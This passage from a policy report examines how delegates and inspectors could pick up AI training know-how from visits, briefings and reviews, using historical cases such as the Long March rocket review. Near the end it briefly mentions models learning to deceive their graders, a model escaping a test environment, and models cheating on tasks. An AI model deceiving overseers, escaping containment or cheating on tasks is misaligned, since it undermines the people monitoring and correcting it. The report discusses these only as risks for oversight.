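| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6× | 4.6 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 9.3 |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 3.6 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| MIRI, higher figure | 60× | 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 4 |

The faster the field moves, the shorter the lead a secret gives, because rivals can get the same saving from public sources sooner. On Epoch's guess, know-how that halves the cost of a run gives a lead of less than four months. MIRI's figures are in one way the most suitable for a state trying to catch up, since they measure the cost of matching a level that someone else has already reached. But that cost falls partly because followers can learn from the leaders' models, so the figures probably overstate the rate of progress for a state that cannot or will not distil. A range of 3 to 8 months per halving seems reasonable.

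Even then, the formula assumes that a method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that this is wrong for the most important methods. In its experiments, a modern transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The paper attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, whose benefits grew as developers used more compute. The evidence for larger runs is thin, because the experiments stop at 10^18 FLOP and the conclusions extend to 10^23.

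If the finding holds, a secret's value depends on the scale at which it is used, so a single k can't describe it for everyone. A method that saves the host three-quarters of its compute might save a state with a small cluster much less. Waiting would also help the state less than the formula predicts, because part of the apparent progress over time comes from increases in scale, and a state that stays small would not get that part.

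Better data also accounts for part of the measured progress, and Epoch's essayist suspects that it may account for most. A delegate can report that a host spends heavily on data for mathematics, but the delegate's state would still have to buy or make such data itself.

The formula also leaves out the help a delegate is most likely to bring, which is news of failed methods. Such news saves experiments, while k refers to the compute in a finished run. Epoch AI reports that experiments take up most of the compute spending at AI laboratories, and that even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which can copy a good deal from the leaders, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. A few reliable remarks about failed methods could therefore save a state a lot of money without changing k. They might not save much time, though. Epoch supposes that a new training run takes about three months, and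 on its guess about the pace of progress, know-how worth a factor of 1.25 amounts to little more than one month of progress. Unless the state has a run ready to start when its delegate returns, the field may have published something just as good before the run is finished.

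## What site visits pass on

A delegate can bring home only the part of a host's know-how that a visit reveals. The most detailed evidence on this again comes from Harry Collins, who followed British physicists as they learned a measurement technique from a laboratory in Moscow.

The physicists wanted to measure the quality factor, or Q, of sapphire. Q describes how slowly a material's vibrations die away, and the mirrors in gravitational-wave detectors need a very high Q. For about twenty years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported values for sapphire of up to 4 × 10^8. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match them, but until the summer of 1999 none got above about 5 × 10^7. Some Western scientists doubted the Russian results, and others wondered whether the Russians had special crystals grown for military use.

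*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes three week-long visits that ended the stalemate. In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group went to Moscow, and soon afterwards a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, worked in Glasgow. Nobody measured a high Q in either week. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying twenty ways of suspending it but never measured a Q above about 2 × 10^7. When they told him, he checked his notebooks and replied that this crystal was not as good as he had said. He came back in the summer of 1999 with another one. After 90 hours in the laboratory over a week, they measured a Q above 10^8, and a crystal grown in America gave a similar result. One of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

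### Trust and technique

First, the visits built trust. After a few days in Moscow the Glasgow physicists were convinced that the Russian results were right, although, as Collins (2001) points out, they had not seen a single high reading. They had seen how carefully the Russians worked and had come to think them honest. They kept this belief through months of failure and the news about the crystal.

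Trust mattered because mistakes in this experiment almost always make Q look too low. A group that gets a low reading can't easily tell whether the crystal or its own technique is at fault, so it has to decide how long to keep trying. The Glasgow group kept trying because it was sure a high reading was possible.

The Glasgow physicists also learned a good deal of technique by watching Checkhov. The experiment involves hanging the crystal in a loop of thread, pumping the air out of the chamber, setting the crystal vibrating and timing the decay. Checkhov pumped for about half as long as the Glasgow group had, and saved the best vacuum for the final measurement. He used a much shorter thread, which was less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. He also replaced their steel piano wire with fine silk, which he greased with lard or by running it behind his ear or across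 the bridge of his nose. The Glasgow physicists copied the ear method and found that only some of them had suitable skin.

Several of these points were already in print. Braginsky and his colleagues had written in a book that a fatty film where the thread touched the crystal was important, and had even suggested pork fat. The book also had a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, but a reader could easily have taken it as schematic. The Glasgow group learned from the visits which published details to take literally. A visit to an AI developer could help in the same way, since dozens of training methods are public and an outsider doesn't know which ones the developer relies on.

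Other parts were harder to put into words. Nobody could say exactly how much grease was enough, but an experimenter could see it after some practice. The leader of the Glasgow group thought the main thing they had learned was patience. They used to accept a Q after getting the same value several times in one morning, whereas Checkhov would keep making tiny changes for days before he believed a low reading.

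Even patience can partly be passed on as a compact insight. Collins suggests that scientists should report in their papers how many attempts a result took, and gives an imaginary example of 17 months and about 165 runs. Similarly, if an AI engineer told a delegate that a method had failed thirty times before it worked, engineers in the delegate's country would know not to give up after the fifth failure.

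It isn't certain how much of the success came from the third week of teaching, because Checkhov also brought a better crystal. The result with American sapphire suggests Russian material was not essential, and the later measurement at Stanford suggests the Glasgow physicist had acquired the skill. But an Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had repeated the Russian results independently, with tungsten wire. So the visits may only have saved time, as stolen papers did for the Soviet bomb project.

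The success also came in Glasgow, where Checkhov could watch the learners work on their own apparatus, suggest a change and let them see the reading improve. A host worried about passing on skill should therefore be at least as careful about sending its engineers to a partner's laboratory as about letting the partner's officials visit.

### What a tour of a data centre shows

A delegate's visit to a data centre would be much shorter, and the escort would not be trying to teach. The delegate could still judge the scale of the site from the rows of racks and the electrical equipment, and could often identify the chips from the design of the racks. The pipes would show whether air or liquid cools the chips, and the cabling would give some idea of how many chips can exchange data at full speed.

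This is enough for a rough estimate of a training run's compute. Suppose a visitor works out from the racks that a cluster has 16,000 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second, and knows that the run will last 54 days. If training uses 40% of the chips' capacity, the total is

16,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 54 × 86,400 ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP,

a little more than Belfield's figure for GPT-4. If the visitor doesn't know how efficiently the host uses its chips and assumes anything from 30% to 50%, the estimate runs from 2.2 to 3.7 × 10^25. A partner in a joint project would probably know the official figure already, so the tour would mainly help it check what the host had said.

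The layout might also help a state that is building its own cluster. A data-centre engineer could notice where the spare machines are kept or how the technicians reach a failed part, much as the laser physicists noticed the metal frame around the capacitor. A diplomat would probably miss both. Satellite images and equipment makers' brochures reveal some other parts of the layout.

A delegate touring a data center would learn almost nothing about how to train a model. The data mixture and the learning rate are in files, and the racks look the same whatever they are computing. The people who chose these settings usually work elsewhere, so the delegate would mostly meet technicians who keep the machines running and may know little about the model.

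### A week with the people who monitor the run

To learn about training, the delegate would have to sit with the engineers watching the run, either in the same room or through shared screens. The table compares a week of this with an afternoon tour, assuming the host hides nothing.

| What the visitor wants to know | Afternoon in the data centre | Week with the monitoring team |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the cluster | Rough estimate | Number of chips working and failing |
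| Cooling and network | Layout and equipment | Which parts cause the most trouble |
| Data mixture | Nothing | Names and shares of sources, if they are on a screen |
| Settings | Nothing | Learning rate, batch size and planned length |
| Reasons for choices | What the escort volunteers | Fragments of conversation, mostly when something goes wrong |
| How to judge a fault | Nothing | One or two examples, if any occur |

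Delegates gain far more compact insights during the week. They could memorise a learning rate in a second and a list of data sources almost as quickly. The most valuable moment might come when a loss spike appears and an engineer says that the last model had one too and recovered.

A week-long visit is still a poor apprenticeship. Checkhov and the Glasgow physicists could make an adjustment, soon see the result, and try again many times in a week. A large training run lasts months, so a visitor who leaves after seven days may never learn whether a decision was right. Often there may be no decision to watch. If the three interruptions that needed much human attention in Meta's Llama 3 run came at random, a week-long visitor would probably have missed all of them.

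A visitor would learn more from small trials than from the main run. Hugging Face's standard trial took about a day and a half, so someone who spent a week with the people running such trials could follow several from question to answer. A host that guards the main run closely but seats visitors among the experimenters would be protecting the less informative work.

Repeated visits help most when the learner practises in between. By the time Checkhov returned to Glasgow, his hosts had failed with twenty suspensions of their own and had many questions for him. A delegate whose own country was training a model could likewise bring the latest problem to each visit. Without that work at home, a delegate who toured the same site every quarter would notice new chips and bigger halls but would not become a better engineer.

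Expertise helps a visitor learn more only up to a point, because someone from an equally advanced developer may already know most of what a visit reveals. The visitor who would learn the most is probably like the Glasgow group, skilled and equipped but missing a few pieces of knowledge.

### What Iraq learned, by one scientist's account

Khidhir Hamza, a senior scientist in Iraq's nuclear weapons programme who later left the country, described a short visit by somebody in roughly this position. His account is testimony and should be read with some caution. Albright and O'Neill (1999) warn in *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Related Technologies* that his interviews contained inconsistencies and that he did not respond when they raised them.

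Hamza said that in the mid-1970s he visited Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, sponsored by a company from which Iraq hoped to buy a particle accelerator. Iraq was interested in separating uranium with magnets, a process whose output depends on the strength of the beam of charged atoms, and he needed to know which sources could produce a strong beam of a heavy element. At the laboratory, he said, "you could talk to anybody". Several scientists told him what to look for and where to buy it. They also told him which research was current, which Iraq could use to come up with an innocent explanation for its orders.

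Hamza said that none of this was classified and that he could have heard it at any scientific conference. The information helped him because he already knew what to ask. It did not give Iraq the skill to run the equipment. Hamza said that buying things was easy but installing and maintaining them was the problem.

Iraq also belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Hamza testified that his colleagues used the agency's database to list useful documents. They preferred not to order these through the agency, in case it asked why they wanted them, so they got many through front companies. If he is right, Iraq used its membership to find documents, but he does not describe learning anything about weapons from the inspectors themselves.

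A state under inspection can also learn what inspectors fail to see. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* says that an extensive secret programme in Iraq went almost undetected until after the 1991 Gulf War, despite annual inspections of the country's declared sites. A former inspector complained in *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector* that the agency had to give notice of its visits and had limited authority when it arrived. Iraq had years to notice these weaknesses and probably did, though neither source proves that it planned its secret work around them.

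The same risk would arise in a joint AI project whose members promise not to train large models of their own. A delegate who helped inspect the host's data centres would learn how inspectors estimate compute and which rooms they skip. That knowledge would help a government that meant to break its promise, even if the delegate learned nothing about training.

### When looking counts as an export

Albright and O'Neill complained that most countries' export laws had large loopholes for what a foreigner learns inside a laboratory or company. American law has tried to cover such learning. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of goods and knowledge with both civil and military uses. Under its *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), controlled technology is released by "visual or other inspection by a foreign person of items that reveals" it, or by an oral or written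 exchange.

If an engineer in California explains a controlled process to a Japanese visitor, US law treats the conversation as an export to Japan, which may require a licence, even if nothing leaves the country. Lawyers call this kind of release a deemed export. *Deemed Exports*, guidance from the American university ETSU, includes laboratory tours among the situations that can involve one.

In *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that an inspection counts as a release only if it actually reveals technology. Briefly seeing a machine does not necessarily show anybody how to make one, and a chance to look is not a release if the visitor never looks. The rules also exclude published information and most results of research that scientists ordinarily publish.

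An older version of the rule also counted it as a release when somebody applied abroad "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). The bureau removed this in 2016 because it thought the provisions on inspection and conversation already covered it. That makes sense legally, but to apply those provisions the government would have to know what a visitor saw or heard.

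It is also unclear how much AI know-how counts as controlled technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the governing statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The order did not specify which items the models were necessary for. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that no export control had previously covered access to these models.

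The department withdrew the order within three weeks. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the department's statement also explicitly lifted the requirement for deemed exports. The order was about using models, not learning to train them, but Mayer Brown thinks its reasoning, read broadly, could apply to foreign employees who develop or maintain AI infrastructure. On that reading, a delegate who spent a week with a monitoring team might also need a licence.

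The law would probably help a joint project, because the government inviting the delegates could also license what they saw. Under the definition, that government could sensibly judge each stop on a tour by whether a visitor would leave knowing how to do something. By that test, the tour could usually include the racks but not a screen showing the data mixture.

### Managed access

Weapons inspectors work under a more practical arrangement called managed access. The host may hide things the inspectors don't need to see, but it must address their concern another way.

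The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* describes how a state can protect sensitive information during a challenge inspection, which another state can request if it suspects cheating. The host can remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and turn off displays. It can limit sample analysis to checking for banned chemicals or their breakdown products, so that inspectors don't learn the recipe for a legal product. It can also limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings of their choice. In exceptional cases, it can allow only individual inspectors into the most sensitive areas.

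The inspectors accept limits too, and may not look for or record information that clearly has nothing to do with the suspected violation. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has covered is not part of that suspected violation, perhaps by lifting part of the cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

Nuclear inspectors have similar rules. According to the US National Nuclear Security Administration's *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2021), the IAEA must arrange managed access when a state asks for it under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider rights. The IAEA must also protect the state's confidential information.

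A data centre could adopt most of this easily. The host could turn off the screens, cover the network equipment and keep the tour away from the engineers' desks. As an equivalent of testing only for banned chemicals, the host could tell the delegate whether a run was below an agreed compute limit, without showing the settings. To check a kill switch, the delegate could watch the host cut power to a row of machines.

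These measures would hinder the delegate more than they hinder a chemical inspector. A forbidden chemical may leave traces in a pipe, but chips look the same during permitted and forbidden runs. With the screens off, the delegate would know that the machines existed but have to trust the host about what they were doing. A power meter would help the delegate check how much computation was taking place, but not what it was for.

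Choosing rooms at random can also miss a forbidden run. If a site has 20 halls and the delegate may enter five, the chance of entering the one with the run is 25%. Over four visits, with a fresh choice each time, it rises to about 68%, but only if the run stays in the same hall and the delegate could recognise it. Pausing a run or moving it to another hall is much easier than moving a reactor vessel in a factory.

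Restricting questions may hinder visitors more than any other limit. In an interview published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, a former inspector in Iraq estimated that early access to the people who had developed its centrifuges would have cut about four years' work to four months. Another former inspector agreed. These are recollections, and Iraq was hiding things, but a delegate who could see every server rack and speak only to an escort would face the same problem.

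Even agreeing on limits on access can take a long time. Gas centrifuge plants enrich uranium and contain designs that their owners want to keep secret. Walker (2017) says in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* that disagreements, particularly over access to sensitive areas, delayed a standard way of inspecting these plants for more than a decade. A joint AI project that waited until its first inspection to negotiate access might finish several generations of models before reaching an agreement.

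Another solution is to choose inspectors more carefully. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars nationals of both the accusing and the accused state from the challenge inspection team. When Libya gave up its nuclear programme, inspectors had to examine drawings and instructions for a bomb. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, recalls that member states left this to two inspectors with security clearances from countries that already had nuclear weapons. The two inspectors used what they read to search for equipment that could have built the device.

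An AI project could likewise send a few specialists who already know how to train frontier models, and have them report only whether the host is keeping its promises. They could ask about settings and look at the screens without learning much new. But most of these specialists work for the companies or the government that the partners want to check.

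## What technical briefings pass on

Delegates at a briefing can ask questions, so the engineer giving it can find out what they already know, which the writer of a technical document has to guess. If a delegate asks why a cluster needs spare machines, the engineer learns that the delegate has never run a long job and can start the explanation there. If the first explanation doesn't work, the delegate can ask again.

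The laser physicists used the telephone in this way. One of them might call a laboratory that had a working laser and say that his own wouldn't fire. Somebody there might well ask where he had put the capacitor, and learn from his answer that his wire was too long.

A briefing helps only a listener who knows enough to ask follow-up questions. A diplomat who hears that a training run broke down twice may not think to ask what the team changed afterwards. Questions also reveal information about the delegate's own country. If a delegate asks whether a certain design change stopped the host's loss spikes, the host can infer that the delegate's country has a model with the same problem. Some governments might therefore tell their delegates not to ask the most useful questions.

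In a governance briefing, the host presents its work and the delegate asks questions about it. A learner may pick up more by presenting to the experts and answering their questions, because the experts can then see where the learner has gone wrong. The best-documented example of this reversed arrangement is an inquiry into a rocket crash.

### The Long March review

On 15 February 1996 a Long March 3B, a new Chinese rocket, tipped over just after lift-off and hit a hillside 22 seconds later. It was carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by the American company Loral. Within two weeks the launch company, China Great Wall Industry Corporation, announced that the fault was in the guidance system. Insurers had already paid out almost $500 million for earlier Chinese failures and would not cover the next launch until outside experts had reviewed this diagnosis.

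At China Great Wall's invitation, a senior vice-president of Loral chaired what became the Independent Review Committee. Most of its engineers came from Loral and Hughes, another American satellite maker. The others came from Daimler-Benz Aerospace or had retired from Intelsat, British Aerospace and General Dynamics. The committee met Chinese engineers in Palo Alto in late April and in Beijing a week later. Kan (2003), in *China*, a report for the US Congress, counts four Chinese participants at the first meeting and 22 at the second. She adds that the committee interviewed more than 100 Chinese engineers and technicians, and that no American official monitored the conversations.

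The Chinese engineers presented the design and their diagnosis, and the reviewers asked questions. The suspect part was the inertial measurement unit, which tracks the rocket's orientation using sensors mounted in pivoting frames. The engineers thought that a wire to the inner frame's motor had broken and that the broken ends had repeatedly touched and separated. This would explain why the rocket swerved three times, for about seven seconds each time.

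The reviewers doubted it because the Chinese simulation had reproduced only the first seven or eight seconds of the flight, and because a single break seemed more likely than a wire that kept reconnecting. Data from another part, the follow-up frame, also puzzled them. The readings stayed flat for the whole flight when they should have gone up and down, and the Chinese had dismissed them as bad data. The reviewers asked the Chinese to explain the flat readings and to test whether the fault could be somewhere other than the inner frame.

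In March the Chinese had themselves listed a fault in the follow-up frame as a possible cause and then ruled it out. The reviewers' most useful contribution was therefore to advise them to reconsider it. The reviewers needed experience to give that advice, but anyone could pass it on in a sentence.

The committee's secretary faxed a draft of its report to China Great Wall on 7 May and the report itself on 10 May. Around 20 May the Chinese began testing the follow-up frame, and they finished about a month later. In September they announced that the fault was in that frame, where some joints between gold and aluminium had deteriorated inside an amplifier.

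### What China learned

The US Defense Department concluded in 1996 that the review had very likely led the Chinese to the true cause. A team from several agencies concluded more cautiously two years later that the Chinese may have found it sooner because of the review. The second conclusion seems safer, because the Chinese already had the flat reading and a simulation that did not match the flight, so they might have gone back to the follow-up frame anyway. But one of the reviewers thought they would have stuck with their first explanation.

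The effect of the meetings is hard to separate from that of the documents. The committee sent minutes, written answers and a report of about 200 pages, and a Chinese engineer who had missed both meetings could have acted on the report alone. But the reviewers could hardly have written it without spending several days asking the Chinese group what it had done, because those conversations showed them which few pieces of advice the group needed.

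The interagency team worried most that the Chinese had seen Western engineers' general approach to diagnosing a failure. The reviewers took odd readings seriously, wanted an explanation that fitted the whole flight, and asked for tests of rival causes. Textbooks cover all of this, but the Chinese engineers saw experienced people apply it to a Chinese rocket. They could use the same approach on missiles, and Kan notes that the same state aerospace organisations developed both rockets and missiles.

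American agencies disagreed about the harm. The CIA found no significant missile know-how in the committee's report, but it considered only that report and only ballistic missiles. Kan says at least three classified studies raised serious concerns, and that one of them, by a Defense Department office, reportedly concluded in May 1997 that national security had been harmed. The interagency team thought China was unlikely to use this guidance system in future long-range missiles but could make its missiles more reliable through better diagnosis. The CIA and its critics may both have been right if the Chinese learned a way of working but very little about hardware.

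China's later launch record suggests that it may have learned something. Kan reports 27 successful launches in a row from October 1996 to the end of 2002, after several failures earlier in the decade. But the Chinese had strong reasons to improve their rockets whether or not they got foreign advice. Hughes had also helped them after a failure in 1995, which was probably more instructive. According to the Defense Department, Hughes showed them how to better calculate the loads on a rocket in flight, and pointed out serious flaws in how they modelled the forces on its nose. The Commerce Department had approved the release of Hughes's report without consulting the Defense or State Departments.

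### What the companies said and paid

In May 1998 Loral said that the Chinese had investigated the crash alone, that the committee had not advised them how to fix the rocket, and that "no significant technology" had passed to China. It also said that the reviewers had agreed with the Chinese diagnosis of a bad solder joint. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that the Chinese blamed a different part after the review. Loral's narrower claim, that the committee ran no tests and gave the Chinese no test data, may well be true. The reviewers could redirect the investigation without doing either, by asking about data the Chinese already had. China said it had needed no help (St. Louis Public Radio, 2003).

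Loral admitted that it had given China the report before consulting the State Department. The company said an employee had sent it by mistake, according to CBS News. On the day the final version went out, Loral's general counsel and export control manager were trying to stop the report, unaware that China Great Wall already had the draft.

Loral's instructions to the reviewers are more relevant to an AI company. At the first meeting, a manager told them that without a licence they could receive information from the Chinese, ask questions, request clarification, and say whether they accepted the conclusions. He told them not to disclose designs or methods that were not public. A reviewer could have followed this advice and still told the Chinese where to look by asking about the flat reading. An AI company's rules would have the same gap if they let engineers comment on a visitor's ideas but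 not volunteer their own.

In January 2002 Loral settled the charges, without admitting or denying them, for a $14 million fine and $6 million to improve its compliance with export rules. In its agreement with the U.S. Department of State, Loral accepted that helping a foreigner with military technology can require a licence even if all the information is public. State Department officials had used the example of an encyclopedia article. An American can give one to a foreigner, but an experienced engineer who produces the same article during a technical discussion may be providing a controlled service, because he has chosen what the foreigner needs to read. This is stricter than the rules on oral release, which might apply to a data-centre tour but exclude published information.

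The State Department accused Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business in 2000, of 123 violations across seven satellite projects, and the companies settled for $32 million in March 2003. In a joint statement (Boeing, 2003), they accepted that Hughes should have obtained a licence, expressed regret, and withdrew Hughes's earlier claims to the contrary. They acknowledged that such help could aid missile development, but not that it had done so. The Justice Department had by then closed its criminal investigations of Loral and Hughes. The settlements are good evidence that the companies should have asked permission, but they reveal little about what China learned.

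In May 1999 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called for effective monitoring of satellite launches in China, so that no unlicensed know-how would pass at any stage. A monitor at the 1996 meetings would probably have prevented the report from going out, but stopping a revealing question is harder. Kan cites Al Coates, an Air Force officer who monitored launches in China, as saying that Hughes employees were often careless about discussing sensitive matters even when monitors were there.

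### Helping a rival to be safe

The Long March reviewers worked for insurers and satellite owners, and no government had decided that China should have their help. But sometimes a government wants a rival to have its engineers' know-how, because an accident with the rival's weapons would threaten everyone. In *Keep your enemies safer*, Ding (2024) asks why the United States shared nuclear safety and security technology in some of these cases and withheld it in others.

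| Recipient | Period | Technology | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | Basic | Shared it |
| China | 1990–99 | Complex | Withheld it |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld it |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared it |

The best-known of these technologies is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code. The early versions were simple. Once Soviet engineers knew that the Americans were putting coded locks on their weapons, and roughly how, they could design their own. American officials could describe the idea in general terms, even in public, without revealing much about the weapons.

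Later locks were much more complicated, and their designers built them deep into the weapon so that a thief could not bypass them. A general description does little to help an engineer fit such a lock to a different warhead. He needs to know what tends to go wrong, which depends on details of his own design that he doesn't want to reveal. The American engineer advising him has learned from American warheads, whose details he can't reveal either. Ding argues that such help works only when engineers from both sides meet repeatedly and come to trust each other, so that they can pass on tacit knowledge without giving away secrets.

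American and Russian weapons scientists had this sort of contact after the Cold War. In 1994 their governments signed an agreement on warhead safety and security that limited the exchange to unclassified information. The scientists could still share a lot, because engineers can often teach a method without discussing the weapon it is for. For example, an American could use a stand-in part to show how to test whether a lock stays locked in a fire. The Russians could then test their own lock at home, without either side having to see the other's design.

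China had less of this contact, although both sides had wanted to cooperate. Hecker (2026), who directed Los Alamos for much of the period that Ding studied, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that after the political opening of the early 1970s, the Chinese were eager to learn and the Americans to resume the collaboration that the Communist revolution had interrupted. Contacts between the two countries' weapons laboratories ended in 1999. Kan notes that in May of that year, the House committee that had investigated the satellite launches reported that China had obtained secret information about American nuclear weapons.

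Four cases are too few to show that technical complexity decided the outcome. Washington had strong political reasons to help Russia, whose weapons it feared might be stolen, and to be wary of China and Pakistan. Ding's account of how the help works is more convincing than any general rule about when governments will give it. It also fits the sapphire measurements, where trust and shared laboratory work both mattered.

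If Ding is right, a host can't easily separate safety help from the risk of leaks, because the long, trusting conversations that make the help work are also the ones in which an engineer is most likely to say too much. Suppose an AI developer wants a partner's laboratory to be able to detect when a model in training is learning to deceive its graders. If the method were simple, a pamphlet might be enough. If it takes judgement, the developer's engineers will have to look at the partner's training runs and talk about their own, and they would probably pass on some general skill at reinforcement learning as they did so.

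RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the history of permissive action links to suggest that the United States would be safer discussing subjects such as risk management protocols and incident reporting with China than cooperating on technical work. It also points out that earlier contact between experts can make later cooperation possible. But experts who discuss only protocols may not get to know each other well enough for that.

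Incident reporting is also riskier than it might seem. The Long March review was an inquiry into an incident, and the most valuable advice was about the cause. A developer could tell other governments that a model had escaped from a test environment, and what damage it did, without revealing much. But if the developer explained which part of training had made the model behave that way, it would reveal something about its methods.

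### Secrets short enough to say aloud

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) examines how AI developers could keep their methods secret. In the paper, "algorithmic insights" means new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. The term covers what this report calls compact insights, but also large pieces of engineering, such as a training system of tens of thousands of lines of code.

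Twenty experts in AI research, safety, hardware and software security judged whether attackers at five levels of ability could feasibly obtain insights by various routes, and whether five increasingly strict sets of precautions would be enough to stop them. Ten of the experts attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten took part separately.

The experts thought even the least capable attackers could feasibly exploit people and poor procedures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the major risks include staff who let something slip in casual conversation, at a conference or at a social event, and that technical controls alone can't deal with these risks. Each expert judged whether a route was feasible, yes or no, and the researchers combined the answers into a score. A high score therefore means many of the experts thought a leak could happen this way, but nobody has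 counted how often it does.

Compact insights are hard to protect. A company can keep a model's weights, which fill a large file, on a few guarded servers, but an insight may be in code, in a design document, on a slide and in the heads of everyone who has to use it. A short one fits in an ordinary conversation. The researchers also found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism at the heart of the transformer. Participants said that an idea this important could get out through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The example illustrates how short such an idea can be, but no such leak took place, and the mechanism's inventors published it themselves.

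A delegate at a briefing is invited to listen and ask questions, and could learn an idea like the attention mechanism from one good answer. But no number of briefings could give him a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code. The host can therefore be fairly relaxed when an engineer describes how large and complicated its software is, but should worry more when one mentions the single change that made it work.

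Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing up knowledge so that fewer people have all of it, and they set out five levels of protection. The first two are ordinary good practice. The third adds formal rules for classifying information and a programme to detect disloyal insiders, and a company could probably adopt it without changing its character. The fourth and fifth include isolated buildings shielded against electronic eavesdropping, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Companies might need a government's help to reach these two levels.

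These last two levels would hamper research. A company can secure its weights without much affecting how its researchers talk to each other, but protecting insights requires restricting those conversations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more for insights than for weights, although they do not estimate how much work would be lost. The loss could be large for frontier training, where somebody has to know how all the improvements fit together.

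Such restrictions would also weaken oversight. An engineer who knows only about data can't reveal the optimiser to a delegate, but also can't tell him whether the training run as a whole is safe. The few people who could would be those the host least wanted at a briefing. It would also be odd for a host to forbid its researchers to speak at conferences while having them take open questions from representatives of eight allied governments.

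### What a government might hear before a run

Governments can do a good deal of oversight without asking about methods. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies committed to assess the risks of their frontier models, including before and during training where appropriate. They also agreed to give trusted bodies, such as their home governments, details that were too sensitive to publish. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what this could include. The table shows what each item on the list would offer a state that wanted to train its own model.

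| Subject of the briefing | Likely help in training a model |
|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Some help with planning |
| Training compute | The scale to aim for |
| Datasets | A lot if the host names sources and shares, little if it only rules out dangerous data |
| Expected capability and risks | A hint of how efficient the host's methods are |
| Monitoring during training | Possibly which warning signs the engineers trust |
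| Location, ownership and power of the cluster | Little beyond what a tour would show |
| Security measures | Almost none |
| Who will test the model, and for how long | Almost none |

Belfield expects companies to regard several of these items as commercially sensitive, mostly because a competitor could use them to work out a company's costs, release dates and likely performance. Those facts are commercially valuable to a rival but don't teach anyone how to train a model. The items on datasets and monitoring matter most for passing on that knowledge.

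The numbers reveal more in combination. A delegate who hears the compute, C, and the number of tokens, D, can use the six-operations rule to work out the number of weights, N:

N = C / (6D)

Someone who learns at a briefing that a training run used 3 × 10^25 FLOP on 15 trillion tokens can estimate that N, the number of parameters, is about 330 billion, even if the host never mentioned the model's size. In a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the parameters that process each token, so the whole model is larger.

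The delegate's government could then compare the expected capability with what public methods would achieve. If a model trained by public methods would need 6 × 10^25 FLOP to do as well, the host has a compute efficiency factor of about 2, which might correspond to three to eight months of progress. Forecasts of capability are rough, so the estimate would be too. Even from an accurate estimate, the government would learn only that the host had found some improvement, which might be a better design, better data or another model to learn from. This could still help a laboratory at home decide whether to look for improvements or buy more chips.

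Belfield suggests that governments compare the same figures (dates, compute, data and expected capability) to see whether they fit together, and ask why if they don't. A host that withheld one of them to hide its efficiency would weaken a useful check on its honesty.

The greatest risk comes from follow-up questions about monitoring. Belfield wants companies to explain how they would notice an unexpected change in a model during training. A conscientious delegate would ask what would make the engineers stop. An engineer might reply that they would stop if the model passed a certain test of dangerous ability, which reveals very little. But she might also explain that they ignore one kind of loss spike and always stop for another, something they learned from the last run. That would answer a reasonable question more fully, but it would also pass on the kind of advice that Marin's engineers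 needed and could not get in a consistent form.

### Outside reviewers

The closest thing to these briefings today is the work of outside evaluators. They take no part in training, but they may need to see a company's private records and question its staff to judge how dangerous a model is. Records of a model's misbehaviour, for example, would help them judge whether the company's monitoring works.

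Such records would probably be much less useful for training a model. They show what a model did and whether anybody noticed. A skilled reader might learn which tasks tend to lead a model to cheat, and that could save a team some work in post-training. The reader would not learn the data mixture or the learning rate. An evaluator could still learn other things in conversation, particularly by asking the engineers why the model behaved as it did.

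A government would value these records highly if it wanted a delegate to judge risk, but it would probably be disappointed if it wanted him to help its own laboratory catch up.

The staff who answer the questions also have to judge what they may say. If the rules are unclear and an engineer could lose her job for saying too much, she has good reason to answer as narrowly as she can. A partner government would then get briefings like those the silent Soviet weapons designers gave the Chinese, and would learn little about safety or training.

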